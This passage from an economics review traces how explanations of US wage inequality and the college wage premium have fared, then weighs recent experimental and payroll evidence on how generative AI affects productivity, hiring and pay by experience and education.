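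Bookkeepers typically earn more than janitors and less than managers, so the job that computers replace is in the middle of the pay range. Employment should therefore shift toward low-paid and high-paid jobs. Maarten Goos and Alan Manning found this pattern in Britain and called it polarization.

The American wage data show a similar pattern. Autor, Katz and Kearney found in *The Polarization of the U.S. Labor Market* (2006) that pay spread out at every level until 1987, with the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles growing by 21 log points between 1979 and 1987. After that, the gap between high-paid and middle-paid workers kept growing steadily until 2004, while the gap between middle-paid and low-paid workers shrank by four log points. In the 1980s, employment tended to grow faster in occupations whose workers had more schooling. In the 1990s, it grew fastest in the most educated occupations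 and modestly in the least educated, while those in the middle did worst.

Card and DiNardo's timing objection was right that the rapid, general widening of wage inequality ended in the 1980s, but a single measure of inequality combined the top half of the wage distribution, where wages were still spreading out, with the bottom half, where they were not. The minimum wage can explain the widening in the bottom half until about 1987. It can't easily explain why low-wage jobs became a smaller share of employment in the 1980s, when a falling minimum made their workers cheaper to hire. In both the 1980s and the 1990s, pay and employment tended to rise together at the same levels of the wage distribution, which suggests shifts in labor demand.

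The task model doesn't solve every problem on Card and DiNardo's list; for example, it has no obvious explanation for the stable racial gap. Economists developed it partly because the older version had failed, as the Economic Policy Institute later emphasized. Its fit to 1990s wages is therefore weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be. The data on job tasks are more independent evidence, since they don't come from wages.

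The argument also has difficulty explaining why demand for college workers as a whole slowed in the early 1990s, which *Trends in U.S. Wage Inequality* (Autor, Katz and Kearney, 2005) describes as puzzling. Polarization helps to explain which workers fell behind, but in the simple model cheaper computers should keep raising the pay of people who do abstract work.

### Katz's turn to the long run

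Katz's account came to depend less on computers. In 2007, he and the Harvard economic historian Claudia Goldin argued that new technology had raised the relative demand for educated workers for at least a century. In their account, wage gaps narrowed for most of the twentieth century because the supply of skills grew faster than demand. They found that demand did not accelerate overall after 1980, and that the main change was slower growth in the number of educated workers. They call this contest between supply and demand the race between education and technology.

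Growth in Americans' schooling slowed sharply for people born after 1951. In *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, a paper for the Federal Reserve's Jackson Hole conference in August 2025, Katz reports that average schooling at age 30 rose from 7.3 years for people born in 1876 to 13.2 for those born in 1951, or nearly 0.8 years a decade. For people born between 1951 and 1993, it rose by only 0.27 years a decade.

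In his slides for the same talk, Katz compares the years after 1980 with 1939–1979 and attributes three-quarters of the change in the premium's path to slower growth in supply and one-quarter to faster growth in demand. This split is close to the one in his 1998 article with Autor and Krueger. The one-quarter covers only the acceleration in demand, not technology's whole contribution.

Katz also estimates that higher returns to education accounted for 75 percent of the rise in overall wage inequality between 1980 and 2000, but only 33 percent between 2000 and 2023. In the slides, he identifies growing inequality among college graduates, including the rise of the top 1 percent, as the other main component since 1980. The gap between graduates and everyone else therefore became a poor guide to inequality after Katz wrote the chapter.

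Mishel and colleagues attributed only 35 percent of the growth in inequality among men from 1973 to 1995, and 43 percent among women, to education and experience, compared with the earlier estimate of 75 percent. They used different years and treated the sexes separately, so the estimates aren't directly comparable, but the difference is large enough that the 75 percent figure should not be treated as settled.

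### The forecast that went wrong

The model's most serious failure was its later overprediction of the college premium. According to Katz, the premium rose until about 2015 and then stopped rising, and the equation that Goldin and Katz published in 2008 predicts a higher premium in the 2020s than workers received. Bengali, Valletta and Zhao say the standard model was already overpredicting the premium before then, having worked only into the 1990s.

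The Minneapolis Fed's *What happened to the college wage premium* finds that faster growth in the number of graduates does not explain why the premium was flat in the 2010s. Supply put about the same downward pressure on the premium then as it did in the 1980s, when the premium was rising. The remaining explanation is slower growth in demand.

The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Labor Day 2025 The Great Crash of the Economists* (2025), a hostile commentary on Katz's talk, treats the near-flat wage premium for graduates since 2000 as evidence against skill-biased technological change as a whole. This goes too far. The number of graduates was still growing, so a flat premium means that demand for them kept pace with supply.

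The newest figures are harder to reconcile with the theory. The log wage premium for graduates fell from 0.626 in 2022 to 0.575 in 2026, according to a paper whose abstract appears in *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. Graduates went from earning about 87 percent more than other workers to about 78 percent more. With σ at 1.4, a fall this fast implies that demand grew about 1.8 percentage points a year more slowly than supply. According to the paper, relative demand shrank, the first sustained fall in a series that starts in 1914.

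Katz leaves open why the forecast failed. His slides list remote work, AI, tight labor markets and inflation as possible reasons for the gap after the pandemic, each with a question mark. They also cite a 2024 article by Vogel, which extends the model Card and DiNardo criticized to include their preferred explanation, the minimum wage. In the simple model, the effect of the fall in the minimum wage shows up as growth in demand. Including the minimum wage makes the slowdown since the 1990s smaller.

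### What survives from 2000

The broad claim that technology raised the relative demand for educated workers in the late twentieth century has survived. Katz still defends it with the kind of industry evidence available in 1999, and later work on tasks has strengthened it by supplying a mechanism. The size of the effect is still uncertain.

Economists have revised the claim about which workers gain from computers. In the slides, the effect of computers is "more subtle" than a steady rise in demand with skill, because the losses fell most heavily on routine jobs in the middle of the skill range. The suggestion that Card and DiNardo trace to Katz, that computers favored skilled workers less in the 1990s, also seems better supported now than it was in 2002. Several later studies found that demand for graduates grew more slowly from that decade on, though none has fully explained why.

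The argument from timing has failed. Inequality grew fastest before most workers had a computer, and slower growth in schooling explains more of the upturn in the college wage premium after 1980 than faster growth in demand does. To estimate their model, Katz and Murphy had to assume that demand for graduates would keep growing at a steady pace, and that assumption has also failed.

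## How the chapter compares with assessments of AI

### Why AI may not favor graduates

At Jackson Hole in August 2025, Katz compared AI with the computers of the 1980s and 1990s. Conventional software mostly replaced routine work, because programmers had to spell out every step. Machine learning systems infer the steps from examples, so they can learn tasks that nobody has written instructions for. In his slides, Katz mentions writing emails, analyzing data and creating presentations.

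Office workers with degrees typically do these tasks, and they gained from earlier computers because machines couldn't do such work. If AI can do some of it, there is no longer a general reason to expect new computing to favor graduates. In the two-group model, software that does graduates' work affects their pay just as adding more graduates would. With σ at 1.4, AI that did as much work as 10 percent more graduates would lower their relative pay by about 7 percent, if nothing else changed.

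Chalkbeat's *For generations, more schooling meant better jobs* (2026) points out that educated workers may turn out to be the best at using AI, and that AI may create some white-collar jobs while eliminating others.

Katz doesn't predict which effect will be larger. According to the slides, factories made artisans' skills less valuable but raised demand for high-school graduates, and computers made clerical skills less valuable but raised demand for experts who make high-stakes decisions. For AI, Katz only asks which expertise will lose value, which will gain, and what new kinds employers will want. Katz is similarly cautious in the written version of the talk, describing the race between education and technology as still relevant but in need of changes to allow for AI, remote work and the way occupations combine different tasks.

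### Experiments with AI at work

Studies of computers in the 1990s mostly compared industries, firms or workers that had chosen to computerize with those that had not. Researchers can often give an AI tool to some workers and not others, or follow a company that introduces one in stages.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer support agents in *Generative AI at work*. At different times in 2020 and 2021, the agents were given an AI assistant that suggested replies, so those still waiting served as a comparison group. Access raised the number of problems solved per hour by about 15 percent on average. The least experienced agents gained about a third, while the most experienced hardly gained at all. *Verified, not generated* (2026) explains that the assistant was trained on the conversations of successful agents and passed their methods on to novices.

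Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang ran a randomized experiment in early 2023 with 453 professionals, who wrote short documents such as press releases and reports. Those with access to ChatGPT took about 40 percent less time and produced better work, and weaker writers gained the most. Katz's slides cite both studies, along with research on software developers and taxi drivers that found the same pattern.

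AI narrows these gaps only if its output is reliable. In a 2023 experiment with 758 management consultants, AI helped weaker performers more than stronger ones on tasks the model could do. On a task it couldn't do, consultants with AI were less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. Models released since then can do many more tasks.

Most of these experiments compare people by experience or job performance, whereas Katz's chapter is about differences in schooling. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomized experiment that compares people by education. AI helped less-educated participants more but did not close the gap, partly because more-educated participants used the tool somewhat better. This suggests that AI could weaken one source of the college wage premium, although the experiment measured performance, not pay.

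### The patent-lawyer trial

People can produce better work with AI without becoming better at the work themselves. Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) tested both outcomes in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* Between May 2025 and February 2026, they gave a Google drafting tool to 90 of 133 US patent lawyers, chosen at random. Attorneys from a separate firm graded the work without knowing who had used AI.

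Drafts scored 0.34 standard deviations higher with AI after about ten days and 0.38 higher after about three months. The first gain is equivalent to moving up about ten places in a ranking of 100 lawyers. Lawyers with less than seven years' experience gained more than senior ones. All the lawyers then corrected a flawed patent draft without AI. Senior lawyers who had spent three months with the tool scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than senior lawyers who had not. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, and their scores became more spread out.

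In Lichtenberg (2026), *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ tackles Gen Z’s AI paradox*, Autor calls AI a "performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer." If that is right, AI could narrow differences in what lawyers produce today but later widen the pay gap between experienced and inexperienced lawyers, since firms also pay for the ability to catch mistakes.

The evidence for the second half of Autor's phrase is thin. Only 24 junior lawyers took the unaided test, seven of them in the comparison group, according to a Korean summary, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026). With so few people, the trial could easily have missed a moderate gain or loss. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* that only 91 of the 133 lawyers finished, though the dropout rate was similar in both groups. Google paid for the study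 and employed six of its seven authors.

*Coach not crutch* (2025) concludes that AI assistance can improve skills instead of eroding them, which suggests that beginners can learn from it. The effect may depend on whether they study the AI's suggestions or merely accept them. Either way, the patent trial can't show how AI affects the college premium, because all the lawyers in it were highly educated.

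### Evidence from payrolls and official records

Researchers can now link AI use to individual jobs and pay, which they could not do for computers with the household survey behind much of the 1990s work. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations in late 2024 and matched the answers to official records. They compared how chatbot users and non-users fared before and after ChatGPT appeared. This comparison removes any fixed advantage that users already had, and so avoids the main weakness of Krueger's computer premium.

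*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider, to compare occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks AI can do or assist with. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a Danish central bank paper, follows firms that first used AI in 2023 and measures how far they departed from their earlier growth. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), by two economists at the investment firm Apollo, compares 321 US occupations using records of what people ask Anthropic's AI to do.

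| Study | Latest data | Jobs | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard | December 2024 | No effect on hours larger than 2 percent | No effect larger than 2 percent |
| Bonin and colleagues | Late 2025 | Firms that adopted AI in 2023 were 11 percent below trend, relative to non-adopters | No effect |
| Edlich and Slok | 2025 | No detectable effect | Real wage growth 6.7 percent lower in highly exposed occupations |
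| *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, August 2026 revision | June 2026 | Workers aged 22–25 in exposed occupations were 19 percent below where they would be had they kept pace with less-exposed peers | Little adjustment in base pay |

The 19 percent gap does not mean that 19 percent of young workers lost their jobs to AI. It arose mainly because employers hired fewer of them, and the authors found no widespread job losses across the economy. The gap has grown by about four percentage points in a year, from 15 percent in July 2025 on the same measure, according to 冷眸 (2026), in *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”*, an article on a Chinese business site. (The 16 percent in the November 2025 version comes from a different calculation, which allows for events at each firm.)

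Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as an early warning, not as proof of cause and effect. The gap is smaller when they account for education, so some of it may come from weaker demand for young graduates generally. Some of the differences began before generative AI, and the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. Remote work could also matter, since it may make mentoring young workers harder, as Katz's slides warn. But the gap persists when the researchers control for remote work and when they exclude technology firms.

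A more direct test is possible in Denmark, where researchers know which employers use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline in young workers' jobs in exposed occupations, but it was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. That is hard to reconcile with chatbots replacing young workers at the workplaces that used them. Bonin and colleagues did find slower growth at firms using AI, but only among those with fewer than 100 full-time workers. Their more recent data can explain only part of the disagreement, because the gap opened in 2023 and grew steadily, so some of it should have been visible by the end of 2024. The studies also define adoption differently, and Humlum and Vestergaard cover only 11 occupations. Bonin and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the slower growth, since a firm's wider strategy may determine both its use of AI and its hiring.

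The Danish central bank's results also differ from those for computers in how graduates fared. American industries that computerized fastest raised their share of graduates fastest, whereas employment at Danish firms using AI fell most sharply among young workers with university degrees. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) similarly finds that the pay gain associated with AI exposure shrinks as education rises. Neither study shows that AI caused the recent fall in the American college premium, but both fit badly with the assumption that new computing always favors graduates.

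Results for new American graduates are mixed. The Census Bureau's *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) finds that, among those with the majors most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent. Part of the change came from a shift to lower-paying industries. But Fairlie and Wu, using the same household survey that supplied much of Katz's data, found in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026) that unemployment among all recent graduates did not rise unusually in the summer of 2026. Both results can be right, because a fall that affects only some majors may hardly change the average, and graduates who take jobs in lower-paying industries are not counted as unemployed.

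### From productivity to pay

AI has spread through workplaces faster than computers did. The share of US workers using a computer on the job rose from 25 percent in 1984 to 47 percent in 1993. In a survey that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, 46 percent of American adults were using language models at work by mid-2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release.

The comparison somewhat overstates AI adoption, because people who try a chatbot occasionally may count as users. In Danish workplaces that offered no encouragement, chatbots or training, about 40 percent of workers in the exposed occupations had used a chatbot at work by late 2024, but only 7 percent used one daily. Where employers provided all three, 93 percent had used one and 28 percent did so daily. Even in those workplaces, only 19 percent reported saving more than an hour a day. As with computers in the 1990s, results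 seem to depend on what employers do besides supplying the technology.

Large productivity gains also don't necessarily raise pay. If support agents solve 15 percent more problems an hour, their employer needs about 13 percent fewer agents for the same workload. Employment avoids falling only if the company takes on more work, for example because cheaper support lets it serve more customers. An assistant that makes novices nearly as good as veterans also lets more people do the job, which tends to lower pay. The customer support experiment compared agents within one company, so it couldn't measure these effects.

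The two-group model shows how much of a productivity gain would reach the college premium. If the numbers of workers stay the same,

change in log premium = ((σ − 1)/σ) × (growth of graduates' productivity − growth of high-school workers' productivity)

With σ at 1.4, AI that makes graduates 10 percent more productive raises their pay relative to high-school workers by only about 2.9 percent. The increase is much smaller than 10 percent because each graduate now does more work, which makes graduate labor less scarce. If AI instead makes high-school workers 10 percent more productive, graduates' relative pay falls by about the same 2.9 percent. If productivity rises equally for both groups, relative pay doesn't change.

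Individual workers may not be paid more even if they do more work. About 85 percent of Danish chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and their employers may not have noticed any extra output. Users who moved to another occupation saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, but they were too few to raise the average.

As with the computer premium in the 1990s, comparing users with non-users would also miss any change in pay that affects a whole occupation.

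### Which part of a job AI takes over

Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, argue that AI's effect on pay depends both on how much of a job it can do and on whether it removes the job's simple tasks or its expert ones. If it removes the simple tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise, so fewer people qualify and pay rises. If it removes the expert tasks, more people can do what remains, so pay falls.

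Autor and Thompson compare two kinds of office clerk. Software took over simple parts of accounting clerks' work, such as entering and adding up figures, and left problems that need more judgment. The number of accounting clerks fell, and their pay rose. For inventory clerks, automation removed some of the more expert work, and the job became easier to enter, with lower pay and more workers. In the full paper (Autor and Thompson, 2026), they note that models based only on how much of a job machines can do would predict similar effects for both groups.

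This theory improves on the older idea of skill-biased technological change because it explains how one technology can help some skilled workers and harm others. It doesn't yet fit the AI evidence neatly. The customer support assistant supplied expert knowledge, so the theory predicts lower pay and easier entry if such tools spread. In the American payroll data, employers hired fewer young people in occupations exposed to AI. That would fit the theory if AI had mostly taken over the simpler tasks that firms give to beginners. But then experienced workers' pay should rise, and base pay shows little sign of that so far. Pay may take longer to adjust than hiring.

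### Does bargaining power matter more?

The Economic Policy Institute, whose economists questioned the role of computers in the 1990s, holds that workers' bargaining power matters more than technology, including AI. It argues that AI threatens workers mainly because employers have too much power over pay, and it recommends stronger unions, higher minimum wages and policies that keep unemployment low. Katz also gives institutions an important role, so he and the institute differ mostly in emphasis.

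Edlich and Slok's results offer some support for this view. They found that real wage growth slowed most among low earners, who usually have little bargaining power, and found no significant effect among top earners. They interpret this as firms keeping the gains from AI by holding pay down. But an occupation's average pay can also change because the mix of people working in it changes, and their study doesn't directly measure bargaining power.

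The hiring evidence is less favorable to the institute. As in the debate over the 1980s, weaker bargaining power should lower pay and encourage hiring. Instead, hiring of young workers in occupations exposed to AI fell while base pay hardly changed, which looks more like a fall in demand for these workers. A generally weak job market for young people also can't explain why those in exposed occupations did worse than others of the same age.

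Bargaining power could still determine how employers and workers divide the gains from AI. Stronger unions could secure training or a share of the profits for people who already have jobs, but they would do less for graduates whom firms never hire. In Denmark, where unions are much stronger than in the United States, small firms using AI still cut back on hiring.
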